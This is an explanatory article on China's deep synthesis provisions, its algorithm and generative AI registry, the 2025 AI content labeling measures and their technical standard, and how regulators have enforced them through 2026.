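# China's deep synthesis provisions and AI content labeling measures

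## The 2023 deep synthesis provisions and the algorithm registry

China regulates AI-generated and AI-altered media through two sets of rules. The Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services (the 2023 provisions), in force since 10 January 2023, govern the services that make such media. The Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content (the 2025 measures), in force since 1 September 2025, govern the labels it must carry. Both address software-generated faces, voices and text that people take for real, sometimes in the likeness of someone who did not consent. "Deep synthesis", the Chinese legal term for the technology, means using deep learning, virtual reality and similar techniques to generate or edit text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes, so it covers roughly what English speakers call generative AI.

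The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, is the lead agency for both sets of rules. It dates from 2014 and is part of both the Communist Party and government bureaucracies. Its main job has always been to control online content. It issued the 2023 provisions jointly with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the Ministry of Public Security.

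The provisions are departmental rules, which rank below national statutes. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), an overview from the law firm Han Kun, places China's AI rules beneath framework laws such as the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. The low rank matters in practice because the provisions contain no fines of their own, so under article 22 regulators have to find the penalty in another law or regulation.

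### From face swaps to "deep synthesis"

According to Sheehan's *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024), a Carnegie Endowment study, official interest began with a television clip. In February 2019, an internet user known as "Face Change Bro" swapped one famous actress's face for another's in a scene from a 1994 drama. The clip went viral, and within two days the user had removed it and apologized. By April, a legislative subcommittee was proposing that the civil code ban faking people's likenesses. In August, a face-swapping app called Zao became the most-downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store within days of its launch, and the public complained again, this time about privacy and misinformation.

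The CAC responded in November 2019 with rules on online audio and video. Article 11 required services and their users to label conspicuously any unreal audio or video they made with deep learning or virtual reality, and barred them from using it for fake news. Sheehan considers the rules rushed and vague about which applications they covered and what a label had to be. Rules on recommendation algorithms followed, signed in December 2021 and in force from March 2022. Article 9 of these rules requires a recommendation service that finds unlabeled synthetic content to label it before passing it on. The 2023 provisions extended regulation from the services that spread synthetic content to the tools that make it.

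In May 2020 the research institute of Tencent, the company behind the WeChat app, published a report that called the word "deepfake" "amateur and unscientific" as a name for all AI-generated media. It proposed "deep synthesis" instead, a phrase Chinese state media had never used. The party's Central Committee still wrote "deepfakes" when it called for regulation that December, but the CAC's draft of January 2022 used Tencent's term. Sheehan could not establish how it got there. To show how many harmless uses the technology had, Tencent had described a far wider field than face swaps. Sheehan suspects this partly backfired by leading regulators to cover the whole field, though they may have meant to do so anyway.

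### Who must do what

The official text, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), has 25 articles. Article 2 limits the provisions' scope to the use of deep synthesis to provide internet information services within China. The English version in AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) omits the words about territory, so English readers can easily think the scope is wider than it is. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the provisions cover a Chinese company that runs a service in China only for customers abroad.

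Article 23 names six kinds of technology, and the list is open-ended:

- generating or editing text, including question-and-answer dialogue
- generating or editing speech, such as text-to-speech and voice conversion
- generating or editing other sound, such as music
- generating or editing biometric features in images and video, such as face swaps and altered gestures
- generating or editing everything else in images and video, down to enhancement and restoration
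- generating or editing digital characters and virtual scenes

The provisions' definition of deep synthesis covers apps that sharpen old family photographs. It also covers chatbots, although the ministries signed the provisions on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT was released.

Most of the duties fall on the provider, which is any organization or individual that offers a deep synthesis service. Article 9 requires providers to verify users' real identities, by phone number, identity card number, company registration code or the state's online identity service, and to bar unverified users from publishing. Article 10 requires them to review both what users put in and what the system produces, by software or by hand. They must also keep logs and maintain a library of features for recognizing illegal and "negative" content. When they find such content, they must deal with it, report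 it to the CAC and other authorities, and act against the user, with measures ranging from a warning to closing the account. The CAC's earlier content rules use "negative" for material that the state discourages but does not ban outright.

Article 11 also requires providers to rebut rumors. If a provider discovers that people have used its service to make or spread false information, it must promptly act to correct the falsehood, keep records and tell the authorities. This duty is an odd fit for a toolmaker, because a faked video of a flood will usually be circulating on another company's platform by the time anyone notices it, and the provider can't control what that platform's users see.

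Article 16 requires a provider to add a mark to everything its service generates or edits, using technical means that don't interfere with use. Article 17 also requires a conspicuous label wherever the result might confuse or mislead the public. It applies to chatbots and writing tools that imitate a person, to synthetic or cloned voices, to generated, swapped or manipulated faces and bodies, to realistic immersive scenes, and to any other service that significantly changes content. For anything outside that list, the provider need only offer a labeling function and tell users that it exists. Much depends on how "might confuse or mislead" is interpreted, and the provider makes that judgment first. The provisions also don't specify what the mark or label should look like, which the CAC fully addressed only in the 2025 measures.

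Article 6 forbids anyone to use deep synthesis to make or spread information banned by law, or for illegal activities such as endangering national security, harming the nation's image, disturbing economic or social order or infringing other people's rights. Providers and users may not use it to make or spread fake news, and anyone republishing news made with deep synthesis must take it from a recognized news source. Article 18 forbids any person or organization to delete, alter or hide deep synthesis marks.

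Technical supporters are the companies and individuals who supply the technology behind someone else's service, for example by selling access to a face-generation model. They share the provider's duties to protect training data and check their algorithms regularly. Under article 15, both must carry out a security assessment, or hire a professional body to do it, if they offer tools that generate or edit faces or voices. They must do the same for tools that generate objects or scenes that might involve national security, the nation's image or the public interest. The articles on real names, content review and labels apply only to the provider, so a model developer that sells only to other businesses can leave those duties to its customers.

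### Putting a real face into a clip

Article 14 covers the person whose face or voice appears in the output. Suppose a user wants to put a colleague's face into a dance video. The app already has the user's verified phone number. Because it offers face editing, it must prompt the user to notify the colleague and obtain the colleague's separate consent, which means consent to this particular use rather than a clause in a general agreement. After the user confirms, the app screens the photograph and the finished clip for prohibited content and adds its technical mark. It also adds a visible label, because viewers could well think the clip is real.

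Article 14 requires the app only to remind the user to get the colleague's consent. The app does not have to contact the colleague or see proof of consent, so a user who lies gets the same clip as one who asked. Content review cannot detect the lie, because a photograph of a private person does not show whether that person agreed. A provider might guess that a film star has not consented to an advertisement, but it has no basis for such a guess about the colleague.

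The colleague does have a remedy afterwards. Article 12 requires the provider to run a channel for public complaints, the identity check ties the clip to a real person, and the civil code protects likenesses. But the remedy depends on the colleague finding out about the clip. These rules probably deter a user who fears being traced, but they do very little about a clip that circulates in a private chat group.

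### How the registry works

The earlier recommendation rules created the algorithm registry, and article 19 of the 2023 provisions extended it to deep synthesis. China has long kept similar filing systems for construction projects, books and websites, and the CAC set one up for blockchain services in 2019. The idea of an algorithm registry goes back at least to 2016, when the legal scholar Liu Deliang proposed one after a student died following bogus medical treatment that he had found through an advertisement on the search engine Baidu. Sheehan also reports that one expert the CAC consulted pointed to New York City's directory of the algorithms its own agencies use. Unlike China's registry, which covers companies, New York's directory lets citizens see what their government is doing.

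A provider must file if its service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The provisions do not define the phrase, and many companies were at first unsure whether it applied to them. The first published batch of filings, in August 2022, included an app that recommends parenting tips. Technical supporters must also file, through a separate process. Baidu has filed for its ERNIE model both as a provider, for its consumer app and website, and as a technical supporter, for the products it sells to businesses.

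A company must file within ten working days of launching, submitting its name, the form of the service, the field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to make public. The CAC's user manual for the system lists further required details, including whether the input data contain biometric or identity information and which open-source and in-house datasets the company trained on. The CAC publishes only a short, nontechnical description and keeps the rest private, citing trade secrecy. The company must then display its filing number prominently in its app or on its website, with a link to the public entry. It must update the filing if its details change, and article 20 requires a separate security assessment for any new product or function that could sway public opinion.

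Article 13 requires app stores to check a deep synthesis app's security assessment and filing, and to refuse, warn, suspend or remove apps that break the rules. For a small developer, this is likely to matter more than any inspection, since an app that no store will carry has few ways to reach users.

In July 2023 the CAC and other agencies issued interim measures on generative AI. Article 17 repeats the existing duties to carry out a security assessment and file the algorithm, but in practice a much more demanding procedure developed alongside the old one. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article by the pseudonymous contributor Bit Wise in the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes this procedure based on official documents, Chinese legal commentary and interviews with several Chinese lawyers who had guided AI companies through it. The interviews took place between April and June 2024.

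A company typically makes the ordinary algorithm filing first, and many products need no other filing. For a generative AI service open to the public, the authorities also want a generative AI filing, which involves a security self-assessment, the service agreement, the rules for annotating training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The company also creates test accounts so officials can try the model before launch. If officials dislike its answers, the company fine-tunes the model and they test it again, sometimes over several rounds.

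No official document sets out what the testers look for, but everyone Bit Wise spoke to agreed that content is their top priority. A draft standard from October 2023 gives an idea of how strict the tests are. According to Sheehan's summary, it required that less than 4 percent of each training dataset be objectionable and that more than 90 percent of a model's answers to prompts on sensitive subjects, such as ideology and politics, be acceptable.

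### Registration or license?

Analysts disagree over whether this is a register or a licensing system, that is, whether the state mostly collects paperwork or decides which models the public may use. Angela Huyue Zhang, a scholar of Chinese law whom Bit Wise quotes, leans towards a register, citing lawyers' observation that many AI firms now only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices and did not need a license before launch. Sheehan argues that, in practice, regulators turned registration into something close to licensing by withholding their acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe.

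The lawyers' accounts suggest that each description fits a different part of the system. They called the ordinary algorithm filing relatively easy and largely a formality, but said the generative AI filing was much harder, with regulators testing the model directly. One of them said a company cannot really fail, since it can always adjust the model and try again, though some companies may have to repeat this for a long time. For a public chatbot, the filing works much like a license, because the company may not launch until the regulator is satisfied.

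The interviews are also more than two years old, and the lawyers contradicted each other on whether companies or the CAC start the process, and on whether provincial offices test models or only forward the paperwork. Several stressed that the procedure kept changing. One said that the CAC was struggling with the volume of filings and was considering applying the full procedure only to high-risk models.

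A lighter path somewhat like that now exists, although it sorts products by their underlying model rather than by risk. An app that calls a model which has already been through the generative AI filing needs only a registration with the local CAC office. In January and February 2026 there were 48 new filings and 46 new registrations, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). In September and October there were 133 filings and 224 registrations. So Zhang's description fits a growing share of products, while their underlying models still go through the process that Sheehan described. That process may be getting faster. Beijing officials put the average filing time at two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026), though this is a thin source. Even so,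 a two-month wait delays a launch in a way that a form due ten days afterward does not.

### What the registry counts, and what it misses

The CAC had accepted 190 generative AI models by August 2024. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reported 748 services by the end of 2025, with another 435 apps or functions on the local registers. The CAC has announced more every two months since. Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) reported 988 services at the end of June, and its *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) reported 1,112 at the end of August. The CAC's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), reports totals of 1,245 services filed and 955 apps or functions registered by 31 October 2026. Foreign companies are also on the list. Xinhua's *7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) carried a July notice of seven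 services that run on phones, including Apple Intelligence.

These figures exclude deep synthesis algorithms, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) publishes separately in numbered batches. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, logged the eleventh batch in May 2025, the twelfth in July, and further batches up to January 2026. A chatbot commonly appears in both a deep synthesis batch and the list of generative AI services, so adding the two lists would count many products twice. On 9 November 2026 the CAC closed the old algorithm filing site and opened a single system for generative AI, algorithm, deep synthesis and blockchain filings, which it announced in its *关于互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线的通告* (2026).

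The totals are also a poor measure of how strict the regulators are, because the CAC publishes only the filings it accepts. In May 2024 the Chinese technology outlet 36kr counted 305 models in the country, of which about 45 percent had completed the filing. But 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions that may never have wanted to release them, so the number without a completed filing is not a count of refusals.

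Model updates are a bigger gap in the register. Developers revise their models constantly, and a revision can change what a system will generate as much as a new product would. Yet the CAC recorded only one change to an existing generative AI filing for September and October 2026, when well over a thousand services were listed. Either most updates do not count as changes or companies do not report them. Bit Wise's sources described continuing contact between the CAC and providers after launch, so officials may know more than the register shows. But the public entry mostly describes the model as it was when it passed.

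The registry also leaves out internal uses. The provisions cover internet information services, so a company that generates video with its own model and does not offer that model to anyone else has nothing to file. Neither does someone who runs a downloaded open model on a home computer. Running a model at home is the obvious way for a person who intends to deceive to make a fake, because no provider checks their identity, prompts them about consent, or adds the mark.

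## The 2025 labeling measures and their technical standard

The 2023 provisions required providers to mark their output but did not specify what the mark should look like. They also did little about the sites where fakes spread. After an earthquake in Tibet in January 2025, for example, many people shared a picture of a child trapped under rubble, which turned out to be AI-generated. The 2025 measures therefore cover both the services that generate content and the platforms that show it.

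The measures have 14 articles, available in English in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025). The CAC issued them with the same two ministries as before, plus the National Radio and Television Administration, which regulates broadcasting. They divide labels into explicit ones, which people can see or hear, and implicit ones, which are embedded in the file's data and which users do not readily notice. Implicit labels identify the content as AI-made and name the service that produced it. The measures also impose duties on app stores, platforms and ordinary users.

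The measures have less legal force than the provisions they build on. The CAC calls them a "normative document", a category below departmental rules. Article 13 leaves penalties to other laws, as the provisions do.

### Why a binding standard came with them

Regulators first tried non-binding guidance. In August 2023, the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published a guide to tagging AI content, according to Inside Privacy's *Labeling of AI Generated Content* (2023). The draft called for a notice that covered at least 0.3 percent of the screen or had letters at least 20 pixels high, according to Akin Gump's *Technical Committee Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standards*.

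The labeling standard, GB 45438-2025, is mandatory nationwide, as are all Chinese standards numbered "GB"; those numbered "GB/T" are recommendations. Article 11 of the measures also requires providers to follow it. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, a newsletter article with a full English translation, argues that a mandatory standard can matter more to compliance staff than the law because it specifies what to build.

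In a Q&A translated in Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*, the CAC explained that the measures assign the duties and the standard specifies how to carry them out. Both came out in March 2025, about six months before they took effect, to give companies time to build the labeling functions.

### The label people see

Article 4 of the measures requires an explicit label on a dance video with a colleague's face swapped in, because face swapping is on the 2023 provisions' list of services that need a conspicuous label. If the app lets the user download the video, the downloaded file must also contain the label.

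The label must contain "人工智能" (artificial intelligence) or "AI", and also "生成" (generated) or "合成" (synthesized). "AI生成" is enough, but a vague phrase such as "special effects" is not. The app must put the label at an edge or corner of the opening frame and keep it there for at least two seconds at normal speed. The characters' height must be at least 5 percent of the frame's shortest side, here 0.05 × 1080 = 54 pixels. Because Chinese characters are roughly square, the standard's own eight-character example, "人工智能生成合成", would be about 432 pixels wide at that height, or 40 percent of the picture's width.

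The Cyberspace Administration of China, which proposed the standard and manages it, set these requirements for each medium:

| Medium | Form of the label | Position | Size or length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Words, or a small raised mark containing "AI" | Beginning, end or a suitable place in the middle | Legible typeface and color |
| Image | Words | Edge or corner | At least 5% of the shortest side |
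| Audio | Spoken words or a rhythm | Beginning, end or a suitable place in the middle | Normal speaking speed, or a clear rhythm |
| Video | Words | Edge or corner of the opening frame, optionally again later | At least 5% of the shortest side, for at least 2 seconds |
| Virtual scene | Words | Edge or corner of the opening frame, optionally again later | At least 5% of the shortest side |
| Chat window or other interactive screen | Words | Near the content, or elsewhere on the screen, at all times | Legible typeface and color |

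The audio rhythm is short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI". The CAC presents it as a less burdensome alternative to speech. The eight-character notice takes three to four seconds to read aloud at the standard's normal speaking speed of 120 to 160 characters a minute. That would be tedious in a voice assistant that has to repeat the notice with every exchange. However, a listener who does not know Morse code, or has never heard of this rule, will hear only beeps, which seem unlikely to warn them of anything.

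Anyone can remove the visible label from the dance clip by trimming the first two seconds or cropping the edge, unless the provider has done more than the minimum. The second kind of label is meant to survive these edits.

### The label inside the file

Article 5 requires the provider to write an implicit label into the file's metadata, the descriptive data stored alongside the content. Unlike the visible label, this duty does not depend on whether the content could mislead anyone. The standard prescribes a metadata entry whose name includes "AIGC", short for AI-generated content, and which holds a line of text with seven fields. If an imaginary provider called SwapApp made the dance clip, the entry could look like this:

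| Field | What it records | Value when SwapApp makes the clip |
|---|---|---|
| Label | 1 if AI made the content, 2 if it may have, 3 if someone suspects it did | 1 |
| ContentProducer | The provider's name or code | SwapApp |
| ProduceID | The provider's unique number for this clip | SA-20871 |
| ReservedCode1 | Optional data with which the provider can protect the content and label against tampering | (empty) |
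| ContentPropagator | The platform's name or code | SwapApp |
| PropagateID | The platform's unique number for this clip | SA-20871 |
| ReservedCode2 | The same optional protection, for the platform's use | (empty) |

SwapApp appears twice because no platform has published the clip yet. Under the standard, when a provider first writes the label, it also enters its own name and number in the platform's fields.

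The values should consist mainly of basic single-byte characters, which do not include Chinese ones, so a code is more practical than a company's Chinese name. A companion guide explains how to form the codes.

Platforms also need to know where to find the label in a file. Each file format stores metadata differently, so TC260 has been adding practice guides to the standard. It adopted the guide for images on 28 August 2025, four days before the duties began. That left almost no time for developers who had waited for the details, although TC260 had released a draft for comment in June. Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Identification Methods for AI-Generated Synthetic Image Content* describes a common scheme for JPEG, PNG, GIF, TIFF, WebP and HEIF files, based on XMP, an existing metadata format. The guide specifies where the label goes in each type of file and includes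 sample code for inserting it.

Most foreign companies also use different metadata fields from the Chinese ones. IPTC, which maintains a widely used set of photo metadata fields, has one for marking AI-generated images that Meta, Apple, Pinterest and Google use. A picture from a foreign generator may therefore reach a Chinese platform with an accurate label in the wrong field. The platform could presumably treat that label as a sign of AI generation, but the measures do not address this case directly.

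### From the app store to the platform

Before listing SwapApp, an app store must ask whether the app offers AI generation and, if so, check its labeling materials (article 7). SwapApp must also submit labeling materials when it files its algorithm or undergoes a security assessment (article 12), and explain its labels in its user agreement (article 8).

Article 10 requires anyone who publishes AI-generated content on a platform to declare it and use the platform's labeling function. This also applies to someone who makes a fake with an open model on a home computer, where no provider is involved, but it relies on that person's honesty. The article also forbids anyone to maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide labels. The 2023 provisions already banned most of this, but the bans on forging labels and on supplying tools or services for any of these acts are new.

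What should happen when a user uploads unlabeled content? Zhang Linghan, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, said that the drafters had given this question considerable attention. Their answer was article 6, which requires the platform to run three checks in order. Inside Privacy (2025) names the resulting categories confirmed, possible and suspected:

- **Confirmed:** The metadata contains an implicit label identifying the content as AI-generated. The platform adds a notice that it is.
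- **Possible:** The platform finds no implicit label, but the user declares that AI made the content. The platform adds a notice that this may be so.
- **Suspected:** The platform finds no implicit label and the user declares nothing, but the platform detects an explicit label or other traces of AI. It adds a notice that the content is suspected of being AI-generated.

In each case the notice goes next to the content, and the platform writes its own details into the metadata. If the user uploads the dance clip intact to an imaginary platform called ClipSite, it is confirmed AI content, and the entry in the published file becomes:

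```
{"AIGC":{"Label":"1","ContentProducer":"SwapApp","ProduceID":"SA-20871","ReservedCode1":"","ContentPropagator":"ClipSite","PropagateID":"CS-55310","ReservedCode2":""}}
```

Only the two platform fields have changed. An investigator who finds the clip can ask ClipSite who uploaded item CS-55310 and ask SwapApp who made item SA-20871.

Suppose the clip has lost its metadata because the user recorded it off a screen or passed it through software that discards it. If the user declares the clip, ClipSite must add the "may be" notice and write a new entry with Label set to 2. If the user declares nothing but ClipSite's software detects the 54-pixel caption or an unnatural edge around the face, the notice must read "suspected" and Label is 3. In both cases SwapApp's name and number are gone, so the new entry can identify only the platform. If the software detects nothing, the clip is posted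 without a notice, and Article 6 does not specify how thoroughly the platform must check.

Oddly, a user's declaration that content is AI-generated leads to a weaker notice than metadata does, and a clip with "AI生成" written across the corner is labeled only as "suspected" of being AI-generated. The drafters may have reasoned that users can be wrong and captions can be fake, but metadata can also be wrong or fake.

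Reposting creates another problem because the standard allows only one implicit label per file, with space for one platform. When somebody downloads the clip from ClipSite and posts it on a second platform, that platform's details presumably replace ClipSite's. The file then records where the clip came from and where it was last published, but not the platforms in between, which are often needed to trace how a rumor spread.

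### Which content needs a visible label

Article 4 of the 2025 measures requires explicit labels only from services covered by the first paragraph of article 17 of the 2023 provisions, which concerns content that might confuse or mislead the public. News reports in March 2025 gave the impression that everything made with AI would need a visible label. China Daily, as quoted by IPTC, reported that AI content "must be labeled both visibly and invisibly".

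The standard makes this limit hard to apply. One of its appendices lists typical services that need visible labels. It repeats the examples in the 2023 provisions, then adds image, music and video generators in general. The last item is any other service that can generate or significantly alter content, so the list excludes very little.

Yet the list begins with the same condition, that the service might confuse or mislead the public, and the standard marks the appendix as informative rather than binding. The provider of a tool that draws obvious cartoons could therefore argue that nobody will mistake them for photographs, or it could see "image generation" on the list and decide not to risk that argument. A cautious company will label everything, since captions are easy to add. That protects the company, but viewers who see the same notice on cartoons and fake disaster images may stop paying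 attention to it.

### What plain metadata can prove

Metadata works well when SwapApp writes the label, the user leaves it alone, and ClipSite reads it. ClipSite then doesn't have to guess from the pixels whether the video is real. The label also gives investigators a lead, because SwapApp can check whether it issued number SA-20871 and to whom.

But the plain version is text that anyone with a metadata editor can change. A file with no AIGC entry may be real, or somebody may have removed the entry. An entry also doesn't prove that AI made the content. Someone could add the label to genuine footage of an accident so that platforms would mark it as AI-generated, or put a competitor's name in the ContentProducer field. SwapApp's records could expose a made-up number, but only if someone asks SwapApp to check them.

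The reserved fields are meant to make tampering detectable, but providers do not have to use them. In the standard's example, a provider uses a hash algorithm to sign the metadata and stores the result in ReservedCode1. A hash is a short value computed from data, and it changes if the data change. On its own it offers little protection, because a forger who edits the fields can compute a new hash. A true digital signature also uses a secret key that only the provider holds, so a forger cannot produce a valid one for the edited fields.

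The signature in the example covers the metadata but not the video, so a forger could copy a correctly signed label from one clip to another and it would still pass. Preventing this requires a signature that also covers the picture and sound. The platform would need a way to check that signature, but the standard lets each provider choose its own protection. C2PA, a specification for signed metadata that Western companies use, has a shared format for this. No signature helps if someone removes the whole metadata entry.

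A watermark, a faint pattern in the pixels or sound, can survive some of the copying that destroys metadata. Li Wenlong, a law professor at Zhejiang University, lists four main ways to authenticate AI content: metadata, watermarks, detection of telltale patterns after generation, and retrieval-based detection, which compares a file with a record of what a service has generated. Li writes in *AI-Generated Content Authentication Requires Cross-Border, Cross-Platform Cooperation on Content Labelling* (2026) that regulators currently tend to combine metadata with watermarks. Of the four methods, China requires only metadata. Article 5 encourages watermarks, and the standard permits them without specifying how they should work.

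The CAC says it did not require watermarks in multimedia files or hidden labels in text because they are still technically difficult or might raise companies' costs. This seems fair for text, where a hidden mark has to survive copying and rewording. It is less convincing for video made by large companies, and the regulator could have started there. As it stands, the system mainly catches people who are careless or honest, since a determined faker can get around it with a screen recorder.

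### Asking for a copy without the label

Under article 9, a user can ask for output without the visible label and does not have to give a reason. The provider may agree if its user agreement makes clear that the user becomes responsible for labeling the content and for how it is used. The provider must also keep logs, including who received the content, for at least six months.

The CAC said the exemption responded to practical needs and requests from industry. An advertising studio, for example, may not want a caption on footage it is still editing. The user must still declare the content and add an explicit label before publishing it, and article 9 does not exempt the provider from adding the implicit label.

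If the user asks SwapApp for a clean copy of the dance clip, the 54-pixel caption disappears but the AIGC metadata stays, with Label still set to 1. ClipSite will read the metadata and add its notice. If the user also removes the metadata and doesn't declare that the clip is AI-generated, ClipSite's detection software has to recognize the fake from the image or sound alone.

The logs are supposed to deter this, but they have limits. Removing the metadata also removes the number that connects the clip to SwapApp's records. Investigators would then have to work out which service made the clip and match the clip itself against what that service has kept. The measures require the service to log the recipient but not to keep a copy of the video. If a fake causes trouble seven months after it was made, a provider that keeps logs only for the minimum period may already have deleted the entry.

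### New rules in 2026

The CAC has since tightened the rules on user declarations for short videos. The 2025 measures required platforms only to offer a labeling function and remind users to declare AI content. On 12 May 2026, after a trial with 12 platforms, the CAC issued a policy on short videos, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued policy standardising short video content labelling*. Uploaders must now choose a label before publishing, according to Xinhua's *China mandates content labeling for short videos* (2026). The options are fictional content, AI-generated content, marketing, reposted content, personal opinion, and "no label required", which viewers do not see. The CAC also told platforms to go back through older videos in batches and correct their labels.

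An uploader can still choose "no label required" for AI-generated content, but this now means making a false statement, whereas before the uploader could just ignore a reminder. The categories also overlap, so an advertisement made with AI fits both "marketing" and "AI-generated", and an uploader who can choose only one may prefer "marketing". Article 10 of the measures would still require the uploader to declare that AI made it.

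The "new rule" that 申 (2026) praised in June, in *AI内容强制标识管理，为技术创新划定红线*, is this short-video policy, which platforms were applying under the 2025 measures, and not a separate law. The commentary says platforms put compulsory AI labels fully into effect on 14 June. It also describes a label that appears within the first three seconds and measures at least 5 percent of the frame's width. Neither figure matches the binding standard, which requires the label on the opening frame and measures it against the shortest side. Both methods give 54 pixels for the upright dance clip, but for the same video turned sideways, the commentary's method would give 96 instead of 54.

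The micro-drama rules, in contrast, are new law. Micro-dramas are serials with episodes of under 20 minutes, which people mostly watch on their phones. The broadcasting regulator's measures took effect on 1 September 2026. Article 34 requires every episode of a drama made with AI to carry a notice in a conspicuous place, according to the text in 新京报's *《微短剧发展管理办法》公布 9月1日起施行* (2026). TechNode (2026) reported that the industry released 367,000 micro-dramas in the first half of 2026 and that AI generated more than 74 percent of them. That is at least 270,000 serials in six months, so the rule affects a large share of the AI video that Chinese audiences watch.

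Article 34 binds the production company as well as the service that shows the drama. Even a studio whose in-house model falls outside the algorithm registry must now label every episode. The article refers to existing national rules for the details and does not specify how much AI content a drama must contain before it needs a label. A serial with an entirely synthetic cast clearly needs one, but the producer of a serial with human actors and a few generated backgrounds has to guess whether the requirement applies.

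## Enforcement and compliance since September 2025

The Cybersecurity Law is the strongest of the other laws that regulators can use to punish a missing label. The legislature amended it in October 2025, effective 1 January 2026, and raised the maximum fine for the most serious breaches to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million. *人工智能月刊* (2025), a digest by the law firm Merits & Tree, reports that the amendment also added a clause on promoting AI safety and development. That clause sets general policy and does not mention labels. To fine a company under this law for omitting a label, the CAC would probably have to treat the omission as a breach of one of the law's broader duties, such as the duty to control prohibited content.

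The 2023 interim measures on generative AI fit the offense better, because they require providers to label images and video, but their penalties are mild. Where no statute sets a penalty, article 21 lets regulators warn a company, criticize it publicly and order corrections. They can suspend the service if the company refuses to make the corrections or the breach is serious. Most penalties the CAC has announced for labeling failures resemble these.

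The police pursue individuals under the public-order law, which allows up to ten days' detention for spreading rumors, or under the criminal law in serious cases.

### Services and rumor-mongers

The CAC and the police divide enforcement roughly by target, according to Qian's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), a study from the Oxford China Policy Lab. The CAC runs "Qinglang" ("clean and bright") campaigns, mainly against services and platforms. It looks for unregistered models and missing labels, orders app stores to remove offending apps, and pursues businesses that strip labels for customers. The police run "Jingwang" ("cleaning the web") campaigns against people who use AI to make fake news. It is unclear how the two refer cases to each other, and Qian notes that the police ministry's researchers have acknowledged some overlap.

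Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026) summarizes 14 cases of online rumors about businesses that the ministry's cybersecurity arm published on 18 August 2026. In Shangqiu, a man surnamed Xue used AI to make a fake video of a car crash and posted it on Douyin. A man in Yangzhou falsely claimed that a company had used AI to generate its official video of a drifting car. Most of the people involved received administrative penalties, and one faced criminal charges.

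According to Xinhua's reports, these cases concerned false information, and none depended on a missing label. The labeling rules would also have done little to help the company in Yangzhou, since a missing label does not prove that a video is real.

### From the first app removals to ByteDance

On 25 November 2025, within three months of the 2025 measures taking effect, the CAC announced penalties for a batch of apps, according to Bird & Bird's *China TMT*, a law firm newsletter. Some generators had no visible labels, either on screen or in exported files, and some had left out the metadata or put it in the wrong place. Some platforms had failed to check uploads for metadata or had given users no way to declare AI content. The CAC summoned the operators, set deadlines for corrections and had apps removed from stores. Its Shanghai office also ran an enforcement drive among generative AI companies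 in this period.

The next round of enforcement concerned accounts that post unlabeled AI content. The CAC published a set of cases on 12 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. TechNode (2026) reported that platforms had penalized 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items. The violations included invented stories, impersonation of public figures and fabricated incidents.

So the ByteDance case of 28 April 2026 was not the first enforcement of the labeling rules, although it involved much better-known products. Jiang (2026), in *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps*, listed three:

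- Jianying, the Chinese version of the video editor CapCut
- Maoxiang, or Catbox, where users create and talk to virtual characters
- Jimeng AI, or Dreamina, which generates images and video

The CAC said recent inspections had found that all three failed to label AI-generated content effectively. It cited the Cybersecurity Law, the interim measures on generative AI and the 2025 labeling measures. Local offices summoned the operators, ordered them to fix the problems, issued warnings and took action against the staff responsible.

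Reuters noted that the CAC gave no details of the penalties. The published measures did not include a fine on the company. The CAC also did not specify whether the products lacked visible labels, metadata or both, or how many files the inspectors had checked. Other companies therefore learned that the CAC would publicly name a large company, but they could not tell exactly what ByteDance had done wrong. English reports differ on what happened to the staff. Jiang wrote of "strict penalties", while TechNode wrote of "stricter accountability", which could mean that ByteDance had to discipline its own employees.

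On 15 September 2026, the CAC published ten enforcement cases, mostly about data security. One involved a Sichuan company that offered AI chat and image generation through a mini-program, a small app that runs inside WeChat. The company had put no visible label on its output, no label on exported files, and no provider name or content number in the metadata. It had also skipped the security assessment. Regulators ordered the mini-program offline.

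HexCode's *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases* (2026) advised companies to check exported files and metadata as well as what appears on screen. The cases in the batch also suggest that the legal basis affects the penalty. Six of the ten ended in fines, and in all six the CAC cited a national statute on cybersecurity, data or personal information. In the labeling case, it cited only lower-ranking rules, including the 2023 provisions, and announced no fine.

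The Sichuan company lost its app, whereas ByteDance kept its three products running while it corrected them. That looks like gentler treatment for a larger company, but the missing security assessment could also explain the difference.

### What the campaign figures count

In April 2026 the CAC began a two-phase national campaign against misuse of AI. It published results for the first phase on 6 July and for the second on 2 September. The table lists these results with two earlier announcements.

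| Announced | Main target | Items removed | Accounts acted against | Sites, apps and other products acted against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 November 2025 | AI impersonation of public figures in marketing | Over 8,700 | Over 11,000 | Not given |
| 12 February 2026 | Unlabeled AI content | Over 543,000 | 13,421 | Not given |
| 6 July 2026 | AI services that broke the rules | Over 6 million | Over 26,000 | Over 14,000 |
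| 2 September 2026 | Harmful or false AI content | Over 5.61 million | Over 49,000 | Over 2,400 |

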